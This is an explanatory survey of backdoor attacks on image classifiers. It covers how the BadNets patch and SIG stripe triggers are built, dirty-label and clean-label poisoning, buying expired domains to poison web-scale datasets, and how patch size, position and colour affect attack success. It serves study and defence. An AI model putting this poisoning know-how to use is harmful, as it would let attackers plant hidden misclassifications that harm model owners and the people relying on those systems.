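# Visible backdoor triggers in image classifiers: the BadNets patch, the SIG sinusoid and the measurement of attack success

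## What is a backdoor trigger in an image classifier?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, and a backdoor makes it output a particular category whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, regardless of what else the picture shows. The classifier performs normally on pictures without the trigger, so the backdoor can go unnoticed in a working system.

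Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early example in *BadNets*. They trained a detector of US traffic signs on photographs in which some stop signs had a yellow square on them and were labeled "speed limit". When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On test images, it classified about 90% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on correctly labeled photographs.

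Two early triggers remain standard test cases. The BadNets patch overwrites a small group of pixels near the edge of the image. SIG, short for signal, adds a faint pattern of sinusoidal stripes to the whole image. *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduced SIG.

### Classifiers, training and held-out tests

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. A colour image of 32×32 pixels is therefore 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns one score for each possible class. Its prediction for an image x, written f(x), is the class with the highest score.

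Training sets the function's parameters, often millions of them, which determine what it computes. The owner collects images with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The labels are the algorithm's only standard of correctness, so any pattern of pixels that helps to predict them can lower the loss, even if it is unrelated to the object in the picture.

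A network can fit its training images and still fail on new ones, so the owner keeps some labelled images out of training and measures accuracy on them afterwards. This held-out test detects a badly trained model but not a backdoor, because the held-out images don't contain the trigger.

### The attack in four steps

1. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target class, t. The usual notation for an image x with the trigger applied is T(x). For a patch, T overwrites some pixels; for SIG, it adds a fixed pattern v, so that T(x) = x + v.
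2. The attacker applies the trigger to some of the training images. These poisoned images sit in the training set with the label t.
3. The owner trains the classifier on the mixture of clean and poisoned images, in the ordinary way.
4. The attacker adds the trigger to a new image from some other class, the victim image. The attack works on that image if f(T(x)) = t.

The stop-sign attack was source-specific because it targeted images from one chosen class and made the classifier assign them to one target class. Most later experiments are all-to-one, meaning that the classifier should label a triggered image from any class other than t as t.

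The attacker has two aims, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a successful attack as one that achieves both. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on test images without the trigger, should be the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered victim images that the model assigns to the target class, should be high. Either aim is easy to achieve alone. A model that has not been attacked achieves the first. A model that assigns every image to the target class t has an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy is only 10% if there are ten equally common classes.

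It is not hard in practice to achieve both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate (ASR). Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, put the BadNets patch on 5% of the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and trained ResNet18, a common network. Clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.7% without poisoning, and the ASR was 100%. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 94.69% and an ASR of 98.08% with the SIG stripes on 5% of CIFAR-10. Attackers usually also want the backdoor to be hard to notice. This is a matter of degree, and neither clean accuracy nor ASR measures it.

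### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

Putting a sticker on a stop sign to fool a classifier is also the textbook illustration of a different attack, the adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker exploits a weakness the network already has, without interfering with its training.

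Gu and colleagues contrasted backdoors with an earlier attack on stop signs, in which other researchers computed sticker patterns that make a network with no backdoor misread the sign. The attacker can't freely choose the shape of those stickers, because it depends on errors the network already makes. A backdoor attacker picks the sticker first and trains the network to respond to it, so an ordinary Post-it note will do.

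The same trigger therefore has very different effects on an honest and a backdoored network. In one traffic-sign experiment, the yellow square lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network, which in this variant had learned to give a random wrong answer when the square was present, dropped to 1.3%. The honest network's eight-point drop matters for measurement because it shows that some errors on triggered images would have happened without any backdoor.

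Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because a classifier is meant to recognise particular features of an image and respond to them, and a backdoor trigger is another such feature. This argument still seems right, but it is about removing the weakness altogether and doesn't settle whether a defender can find a given backdoor.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

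Every poisoned image carries the label t. It can get there in two ways.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker relabels images from other classes as the target class. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, the experimenters picked training images at random from outside the target class, put a white 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed the label to class 0. Class 0 in CIFAR-10 is "airplane", so the training set would contain frogs and trucks with a white square and the label "airplane".

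Anyone who looks at the relabelled images can see that their labels are wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily an inspector would find them. They hid 100 relabelled images among the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and ranked the full set by how badly each label fitted that classifier's scores. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, and finding just one, such as a mislabelled frog with a white square, might be enough to reveal the attack.

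In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Barni and colleagues chose the German 50 km/h speed-limit sign as a target and added the stripes to 20% of its training images. An inspector would find these images correctly labelled. At test time, they added somewhat stronger stripes to pictures of other signs, and the network classified many of them as 50 km/h signs. A clean-label attack needs more poisoned images because the network can already recognise the target class without the stripes.

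Most studies pair the patch with dirty labels and the stripes with clean ones, but the labeling is not part of the trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses a 5×5-pixel BadNets patch on target-class images only and leaves every label unchanged. A row marked "BadNets" in a results table can therefore refer to either a dirty-label or a clean-label attack.

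### What the attacker controls

The two original papers also assumed very different attackers.

In the main scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user who lacks computing power has an outside company train the network and return the finished parameters. The company is the attacker. It can add training images, change labels, alter the settings of the training algorithm or even write in parameters by hand. But it can't add a separate trigger detector, because the user has fixed the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers. The user also tests the network on held-out images that the attacker has never seen, and rejects it if its accuracy is below a required level. In a second scenario, the user downloads a backdoored network and adapts it to a new task.

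The SIG attacker is much weaker. Barni and colleagues assumed that this attacker has access to a fraction of the target class's training images, cannot change labels, knows nothing about the network and does not train it.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes one way an attacker could get that sort of access. Large image collections often circulate as lists of web addresses with a caption for each. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture to whoever downloads the collection next. According to Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way. That is about 40,000 of the collection's roughly 400 million captioned images. The buyer controls the pixels but not the caption, roughly like the SIG attacker, but can still serve a picture that contradicts the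 caption.

Later work also uses the BadNets patch in this weaker setting, where the attacker can only poison the training data. Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack this way, with ordinary training, and found that 75 relabelled images, 0.15% of CIFAR-10, were enough. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists BadNets among the attacks that need only the data, as do Tajalli and colleagues. Unless a recent paper states otherwise, "BadNets" refers to a dirty-label attack by someone who alters part of the training set and nothing else.

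### The datasets and the two poisoning rates

Nearly all the measurements come from a few public collections of images.

- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28×28 pixels, ten classes with about 6,000 training images each.
- GTSRB: German traffic signs in colour, 43 classes, 39,209 training and 12,630 test images, usually resized to 32×32 pixels. Barni and colleagues used the 16 largest classes.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels, ten classes, 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes.
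- ImageNet subsets: selections from a collection of over a million photographs, among them Imagenette (ten easily distinguished classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64×64 pixels).

The number of classes matters because there are two ways to express how much of a dataset is poisoned. The global poisoning rate divides the number of poisoned images by the size of the whole training set, while the class poisoning rate divides it by the size of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 500 poisoned images give a global rate of 1% and, if all of them come from the target class, a class rate of 10%. Han and colleagues used this amount in their clean-label tests. *Checkerboard* (2026), a study of another clean-label trigger, gives both rates for every dataset, and they can differ widely.

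| Training set | Images | In target class | Poisoned | Global rate | Class rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 1% | 10% | Han and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | *Checkerboard* |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | *Checkerboard* |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 129,395 | 1,300 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | *Checkerboard* |

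A clean-label attack can poison only images of the target class, so its global poisoning rate cannot exceed that class's share of the training set, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Dirty-label attacks don't have this limit. Tajalli and colleagues wanted to compare ten attacks at a global rate of 5%, but for the clean-label attacks they had to use 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which meant poisoning 70% and 80% of the target class, respectively.

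Poisoning every image of a class defeats the purpose of a backdoor. When Turner and colleagues did this, the network relied entirely on the trigger to recognise that class and misclassified all of its clean test images.

Papers don't always make clear whether a poisoning rate is a share of the target class (the class rate) or of the whole training set (the global rate). *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) switches to the class rate for clean-label attacks, and uses 0.5 for SIG because its ASR was only 48.18% at 0.1. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* uses a global rate of 5% for SIG. On CIFAR-10, both rates amount to 2,500 images, but a reader who took both as global would think the first study had poisoned ten times as many images as the second.

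### Why studies still use two old triggers

The patch and the stripes are old by the standards of this field, and newer triggers are far harder to see. Researchers still use them partly for comparison. Wu and colleagues chose both classic and recent attacks for their benchmark, reasoning that comparing the two shows how far the field has come. They also left out methods with many steps and settings because other people struggle to reproduce them, whereas a white square is very easy to reproduce.

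Another reason is that many recent studies use triggers to investigate something else. They need a supply of backdoored models, or a known attack to hold constant while another factor varies. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), a study of networks that take other networks as input, uses 200 ResNet18 models trained with a 3×3 BadNets patch from a public toolbox. Each has a clean counterpart with the same settings and random seed, so the two differ only in their training data. Han and colleagues tested their defence on attacks that keep the BadNets or SIG trigger fixed and vary which images receive it. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses SIG as one of two triggers in a study of active learning, where an algorithm picks the images that people will label.

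The BadNets patch replaces pixels in one part of the image, while the SIG sinusoid adds to pixels across the whole image. Together they represent a wide range of triggers, but not the ones that are hardest to defend against. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that many older defences work against a fixed, reusable patch but struggle when the trigger changes from image to image. The BadNets patch is the easiest test available for a defence, and failing it is a serious problem.

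## How does the BadNets patch trigger work?

The BadNets trigger is a small fixed pattern pasted over part of an image. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, use the standard formula for it:

T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, and m is the mask, an array the same size as the image. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask is 1 inside the patch, where the formula gives p, and 0 everywhere else, where it gives x.

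For example, a white 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner of a 32×32 photograph covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, or 0.9%. The mask is 1 at those nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015. In a colour photograph, the patch covers 27 of the 3,072 colour values. A red value of 120 inside the square becomes 255, and pixels outside the square keep their original values.

The patch replaces the pixels beneath it with the same values in every picture, so triggered images of a frog and a truck have nine identical pixels in the same place. The size of the change depends on the pixels being replaced, so a white square on a white sky changes almost nothing.

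Mask values between 0 and 1 mix the two images instead of replacing one with the other. In the Blended attack, which Wu, Sun and colleagues compare with the patch, the mask m is 0.2 across the whole image and the trigger image p is a picture of Hello Kitty, which appears faintly over every poisoned photograph.

Studies use the name "BadNets" for triggers that vary in pattern, size and position. Examples include a single bright pixel, a white square, a black-and-grey square, a tiny checkerboard, and a 16×16 block in a 224×224 image.

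### The original experiments on digits

Gu and colleagues began in 2017 with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a standard convolutional network, whose early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and measure how well each spot matches them. Its later, fully connected layers turn those measurements into a score for each digit. When trained on clean data, the network had an accuracy of 99.5%.

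BadNets tests two triggers on MNIST, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom-right corner. This corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker puts the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gives the copies the labels they want, adds them to the training set and retrains the network. In some cases the attacker also has to change the training settings before the error settles, which is possible for an outside company that trains the network but not for someone who can only tamper with the data.

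The source-specific version makes the network classify one digit as one other digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. They measured error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so if the attacker wants a triggered 1 to be classified as a 5, "5" counts as correct and a low error means a successful attack. The highest error was 0.09%, for 1 to 5, which is an ASR of 99.91%. On clean images, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data, and for some pairs it was slightly lower.

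In the all-to-all version, the trigger makes the network label each digit as the next one up. This seems harder than outputting "5" whenever the bright pixel appears, because the network still has to recognise the digit and then shift the label. The error on triggered images was 0.56%, so the attack worked more than 99% of the time. The error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor.

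The attack worked when triggered copies made up 10% of the training set, and larger shares raised the error on clean images. Later experimenters have needed far fewer triggered copies. MNIST is also an unusually easy test for the attack, since few real collections of photographs have a corner that is always dark.

### Stickers on traffic signs

The second set of experiments used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The network was Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions of an image that may contain an object and then classifies each region. Gu and colleagues made three stickers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat on the lower part of the sign. They could scale the sticker to the sign because the dataset records where each sign is, but they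 couldn't tilt it to match because the dataset doesn't record the sign's angle.

They trained one network per sticker to read marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Marked stop signs read as speed limit | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
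| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues concluded that all three networks would pass a validation test, because their average clean accuracy was close to the honest network's. That is fair if the user looks only at the average, but checking each class separately would have given reason to suspect a problem. All three networks were worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, and the bomb network was worse by 12 points.

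The Post-it test, in which the yellow-square network misread a real stop sign, shows that a physical object can set off a backdoor learned from digitally edited images. The test used only one photograph of one sign, so it doesn't measure how reliably this happens.

In the experiment with random wrong answers, the honest network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% overall, but it fell much more on speed-limit signs (from 88.3% to 72.6%) than on warning signs (from 91.0% to 87.2%). One plausible reason is that a sticker on the lower part of a speed-limit sign hides some of what makes the sign recognisable.

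### What Gu and colleagues saw inside the networks

In the backdoored MNIST networks, some first-layer filters had specialised in detecting the trigger. Gu and colleagues could identify these filters in images of the weights, for both the single-pixel trigger and the pattern trigger.

They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. They attribute this to signs, and therefore stickers, appearing at many sizes and angles, which a single small filter can't match. The network probably detects the sticker over several layers, as it does other complex shapes. In the last convolutional layer, however, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. The sticker didn't affect the other neurons in that layer. A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes, and it is active when that number is high.

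This matters when someone downloads the trained network, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains only the fully connected ones for a new task, which is a common practice. Gu and colleagues did this using only clean images of Swedish traffic signs in five classes. The retraining left the neurons that respond to the sticker unchanged, and they still fired when it appeared on a Swedish sign.

The backdoor still had an effect, but a much weaker one than before. The Swedish network built on the backdoored US network had an accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. The one built on a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points with the backdoor and 2.5 points without it. The attacker also no longer chose which wrong answer the network gave, because the attack only had to lower accuracy.

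Gu and colleagues then multiplied the weights feeding the three groups of neurons. A factor of 20 reduced accuracy on signs with the sticker to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version. An attacker who can only poison data cannot multiply the weights.

### Size

Bigger patches work better, sometimes much better. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, ran the most systematic test of the plain BadNets patch. They trained 11,120 backdoored models, most of them with square patches whose sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, and they poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images, changing the labels. In one setting, going from 6% to 8% raised the ASR of a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. In another, the ASR of AlexNet, an older network, stayed near 10% on MNIST with the two smaller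 sizes and reached up to 80% with the largest. They concluded that patch size affects the ASR more than the poisoning rate does, at least within the ranges they tried.

Two features of this study limit how far its results generalize. First, even its largest patch is small compared with the usual 3×3 square on a 32×32 image, which spans 9.4% of the width. Second, Abad and colleagues took networks already trained on other photographs and froze nearly all their layers, so most of the networks couldn't learn new filters for the patch as the MNIST network did. When they froze AlexNet to the same degree, its ASR was close to zero, and they had to unfreeze more of it to get a backdoor. They also conclude that the attack works better when more of the network can change.

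In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues varied the patch size in two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The first, by Turner and colleagues, slightly distorts target-class images to make them harder to recognise, then adds the patch. In the second, the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker adjusts the poisoned images until the network's internal representation of them resembles that of a patched image. The patch appears only at test time. Each figure comes from 100 trials, with standard errors mostly between 3 and 5 points.

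| Attack | 3×3 patch (0.9% of image) | 5×5 patch (2.4%) | 8×8 patch (6.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Hidden-trigger attack | 20% | 33% | 69% |

The original papers used a 3×3 patch for the first attack and an 8×8 patch for the hidden trigger. At those sizes the attacks look fairly similar, with success rates of 86% and 69%, but with a 3×3 patch for both, the gap is 66 percentage points. The attacks also differed in network and training method, but Schwarzschild and colleagues were right to conclude that backdoor attacks should be compared at identical patch sizes. Their benchmark fixes the size at 5×5.

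### Position

No single patch position is best. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that the four corners worked about equally well, while small patches did badly in the middle, with an ASR of around 10% for most networks. On Tiny ImageNet, patches in the middle worked, while those in the corners mostly had an ASR near 0%. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are less often centred, but this is only a guess, and the frozen layers may also be part of the reason.

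In convolutional networks, the attack depends heavily on the patch being in the same place in training and at test time. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a black-and-grey 3×3 square in the corner and found that moving the square two or three pixels in the test images cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%.

Flipping the test image from left to right, which moves the BadNets patch to the opposite corner, cut the attack success rate (ASR) to about 1%. The ASR of an attack with a symmetric trigger stayed at 95.7% after the same flip, so the BadNets patch failed because of its new position, not because flipping damaged the image.

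The backdoor depends less on the patch's position if that position varies during training. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images in training, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% under the same changes at test time. Fixed and moving BadNets patches are therefore quite different test cases for any defence that transforms the image, and a results table should specify which one was used.

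#### Transformers

Vision transformers handle position differently. They cut an image into square tiles, often 16×16 pixels, and compute how relevant each tile is to every other. To measure how this affects patch triggers, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, trained with the patch in one place, tested it in every possible place, and averaged the attack success rate over all of them.

In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the attack worked only when the 3×3 patch was exactly where it had been in training, and the success rate averaged about 10% over the 900 possible positions. In an ImageNet transformer trained with a patch that replaced the centre tile, the success rate averaged 99.3% over all 196 tiles. With a fainter pattern added to the centre tile instead of replacing it, the average was 79.8%, and the success rate was lowest in the four corners.

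The comparison is a little unfair to the convolutional network. Its patch moved one pixel at a time, while the transformer's patch moved a whole tile at a time and so always filled a tile exactly. The experiment didn't test patches that straddle two tiles, as a real sticker usually would.

The result also doesn't hold for every patch on a transformer. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues compare their own attack with a standard 16×16-pixel BadNets patch, which mostly failed outside its training position. In that position, its ASR was between 97.8% and 99.9% on four datasets. Averaged over all tiles, its ASR was 14.5% on CIFAR-10, 14.3% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.2% on the full ImageNet. These averages are hard to reconcile with 99.3%. The training position may explain some of the gap, because a faint pattern placed in the top-left tile during training worked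 only in that tile's row and column.

Liu and colleagues also alternated the faint pattern between two positions during training. A single central position had given an average of 79.8%. Three pairs of positions away from the corners raised this by about 10 points, but a pair of opposite corners gave only 68.8%.

Some newer networks don't process the whole image. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and a router that sends each tile of the image to a few of them, and several such models save computing time by discarding the tiles that the router ranks lowest. Te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025) point out in *BadPatches* that a patch in a dull corner may then reach no sub-network. The tiles that survived in their examples nearly always contained edges or foreground objects. When they put the trigger in the most prominent tiles of each image, more than 83% of attacks succeeded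 with only 0.01% of the training images poisoned. A low ASR for a corner patch is therefore weak evidence that such a model resists backdoors, because the model may have discarded the corner.

### Colour and pattern

The network must be able to distinguish the patch from what is normally there. On MNIST, Abad and colleagues found that a black patch in the corner mostly failed, because the corner is already black, and a white one worked. Their results on colour datasets were less consistent, and no colour was best for every dataset and network. Small black or white patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images failed on every network except AlexNet, where a randomly chosen green succeeded. On Tiny ImageNet, a large green patch in the corner reached an ASR of up to 40%, while most other corner patches stayed near zero.

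Wu, Sun and colleagues compared patch patterns in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. They put a 3×3 patch on 500 randomly chosen images of the target class, airplanes, which poisoned 1% of the training set. A patch of alternating black and white pixels had an attack success rate of 42.0%, compared with 12.1% for an all-black patch and 10.4% for an all-white one. With 2.5% of the training set poisoned, the rates were 78.3%, 34.1% and 37.4%, respectively.

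The alternating pattern does far better at both rates. The difference between black and white is too small to be meaningful, since it changes direction between the two rates, and what appears to be the same alternating patch in the same setting scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper. Photographs often have plain dark or pale corners, so a solid patch is easier to confuse with the background than nine pixels that alternate between black and white. The target class, airplane, may have made this worse for the white patch, since many airplane photographs have pale sky in the corner.

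The exact arrangement of the pixels can matter even more. Schwarzschild and colleagues swapped the patches of two clean-label attacks, resizing each to fit. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack fell from 86% to 2%. The swap affected the hidden-trigger attack much less, and it still succeeded 51% of the time.

Dirty-label attacks on larger objects seem to be less sensitive to the trigger's colour. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of object detectors, tested square triggers on traffic signs. It used a blue square in its main experiments, then tried green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares on two detectors, both to make the detector mislabel a sign and to make it miss the sign altogether. The success rates hardly changed, and blue often had the lowest. The only clear drawback was that the multicoloured square reduced one detector's performance on clean images.

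These experiments all use the same colours in training and at test time, but Li and colleagues also changed the brightness of their black-and-grey square after training. Making the grey pixels darker reduced the ASR sharply, while making them brighter had little effect. For this patch, at least, the network had learned something closer to a minimum contrast at that position than to exact pixel values.

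### Patches on real objects

A printed sticker never looks exactly like the digital patch. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested printed triggers on fruit, crockery and food packaging, photographed with two ordinary phones. It attributes uneven colour, blurred edges and small errors in size to printing alone. Photographing the sticker then adds variation in distance, angle and lighting.

The fixed patch did badly in the one direct test with photographs, as one would expect given how much a shift of three pixels matters. Li and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary BadNets network failed to give the attacker's label for the photographs, while the network trained on randomly flipped and shrunken poisoned images gave it for all of them. The test covered only a handful of images, but the result fits the paper's digital measurements. It is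 also consistent with the Post-it test, because the stickers in Gu and colleagues' training images varied in size and position along with the signs.

Objects that people wear have worked much better. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested face-recognition networks with real accessories, at a high poisoning rate of 25%. On VGG16, a common convolutional network, coloured dots and sunglasses had an ASR of 100%, white tape 98% and an earring 69%. With no object, the ASR was 10%. On a second network the earring rose to 85% and the tape fell to 81%, so the ranking of objects depends on the network. Worn objects have an advantage over a sticker in a corner of the image. Sunglasses, for example, are always on the eyes, so their position relative to the face is nearly the same in every photograph.

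*DETOUR* (2026), an attack on object detectors, builds its trigger from a three-dimensional object and describes each copy by its position, size and viewing angle. It also reports that patch triggers keep much of their effect in neighbouring tiles, as Liu and colleagues found for some patches on transformers. Such a trigger needs less careful placement in a real scene.

Physical triggers are also less precise than a 3×3 pattern, because similar objects can set off the same backdoor. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) trained 50 face-recognition networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger: sunglasses, bow ties, fake moustaches, hats and masks in various colours. They pasted the accessories in digitally, and on average 99% of the triggered faces were misclassified as intended. They then searched a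 second collection of similar but not identical accessories for items that would set off each backdoor. For 92% of the networks, the item their method picked fooled the network more than 80% of the time.

They ran the same search on ten networks that had no backdoor. For half of them, it also found an accessory that made the network classify more than 80% of faces as a single identity. Raj and colleagues regard these as backdoors that arose by accident in ordinary training. The search looked for the worst case by choosing the accessory, its size and its place on the face, so someone who simply puts on a hat is much less likely to have that effect. Still, a high success rate with a worn object is not enough to show that anyone poisoned the network. Showing that requires testing the same object on a network trained without poison.

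## How does the sinusoidal SIG trigger work?

The SIG trigger adds a faint wave of brightness to the whole image, which puts light and dark vertical stripes over whatever the picture shows. Barni and colleagues define the wave with one formula:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here i is a pixel's row, j is its column (counted from 1 at the left edge), and m is the image's width in pixels. The frequency f is the number of full waves across the image, and the trigger strength Δ is the most that any pixel can change. Later papers, such as the backdoor defence paper *UltraClean* (2023), repeat this formula unchanged.

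The row index i doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so every row gets the same wave and the stripes are vertical. Barni and colleagues call the signal horizontal because it varies from left to right. In colour photographs, they add the same values to the red, green and blue channels, which makes a pixel lighter or darker without tinting it.

Their main experiment used traffic signs 32 pixels wide, with f = 6 and Δ = 20. Six full turns spread over 32 columns come to 67.5 degrees per column, which gives these values for the first eight:

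| Column j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 67.5° | 135° | 202.5° | 270° | 337.5° | 405° | 472.5° | 540° |
| Change in pixel value | +18.5 | +14.1 | −7.7 | −20 | −7.7 | +14.1 | +18.5 | 0 |

Columns 9 to 16 have the same values as columns 1 to 8 with the signs reversed, and columns 17 to 32 repeat the first 16. One wave is about 5.3 columns wide.

The stripes leave every eighth column unchanged and alter the other 28, or 2,688 of the image's 3,072 colour values. The average size of the change across the image is 12.6, about 5% of the full range. A white 3×3 patch changes at most 27 values, but by as much as 255 each.

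### Clipping

A stored image can't hold values below 0 or above 255, so software clips any result outside this range to the nearest limit. A pixel of 120 in column 4 becomes 100, as the formula requires. A pixel of 250 in column 1 should become 268.5 but stops at 255, so it rises by 5 instead of 18.5. A pixel of 10 in column 4 falls to 0 instead of −10.

Clipping weakens the trigger in very bright or very dark areas, so the trigger is no longer identical in every image. Clipping also affects strong stripes more than weak ones. A pixel of 220 can rise by only 35, whether Δ is 40 or 80, so doubling Δ does not double the change everywhere.

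### The ramp and the triangle

Barni and colleagues did not use stripes on MNIST. They used a ramp, which makes the image steadily brighter from left to right:

v(i, j) = jΔ/m

MNIST images are 28 pixels wide, so a ramp with Δ = 30 adds about 1 brightness level to the first column, 15 to the fourteenth and 30 to the last. The added brightness rises by only about 1 level per column.

The SIG attack uses a ramp on digit images because their background is dark and nearly even. People hardly notice a background that brightens this slowly, but a network can detect it easily because little else there varies. The ramp is also never negative, which matters on a black background because clipping would remove every dark stripe of a sine wave and leave only the light ones.

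Barni and colleagues found in tests, for which they give no figures, that a network has difficulty detecting a ramp in complex, textured photographs such as those of traffic signs. One likely reason is that a ramp resembles the gradual changes in brightness that shadows and uneven light already cause in photographs. Another may be that each filter in a network's first layer covers only a few neighbouring pixels. A ramp of strength 20 on a 32-pixel-wide image changes the difference between neighbouring columns by about 0.6, while stripes of the same strength change it by up to 22.

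Barni and colleagues described the stripes as almost but not perfectly invisible at Δ = 20. They suggested that a local pattern might suit traffic signs better and left the search for the best signal to future work.

Barni and colleagues also used a triangle trigger on MNIST, alongside the ramp. The paper gives the added brightness as jΔ/m in the left half of the image and (m − j)Δ/m in the right half. With Δ = 30, it rises from about 1 at the left edge to 15 in the middle, then falls to 0 at the right edge. The slides for their conference talk have the two formulas swapped, so the added brightness falls from about 29 at the left edge to 15 in the middle, then rises to 30 at the right edge. Anyone reproducing the experiment has to choose between the two versions. In both, half of the triangle is identical to the ramp.

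### Poisoning only the target class

The stripes, the ramp and the triangle all serve as triggers in a clean-label attack. The attacker adds the trigger v to a fraction α of the target class's training images. The altered images replace the originals, so the training set stays the same size.

The fraction α is the class poisoning rate. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so α = 0.3 means about 1,800 poisoned images, or 3% of the whole training set. The traffic sign dataset has 16 signs with about 1,000 training images each, so α = 0.2 means about 200 poisoned images, or 1.25% of the set.

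The attacker alters only images from the target class, and so doesn't have to decide in advance which class the victim images will come from. Barni and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier attacks, and it is one over source-specific attacks, such as the one that turned stop signs into speed-limit signs. But this freedom doesn't depend on clean labels, because a dirty-label attack that relabels images from every other class also works on victim images from any class.

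Choosing α is the hard part. The trigger must be sufficient for the network to assign the label t, so that a triggered image of something else also gets that label, but not necessary, because the network must still recognise ordinary images of the target class. If α is too small, the network has too few triggered examples to learn from. If α is too large, the network can identify the class in training from the trigger alone and doesn't learn what the class looks like.

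Barni and colleagues observed the lower limit on MNIST, where the attack weakened rapidly once α fell below 0.2. They did not reach the upper limit, because the networks still classified clean digits with more than 97% accuracy at 0.4, the largest value they reported.

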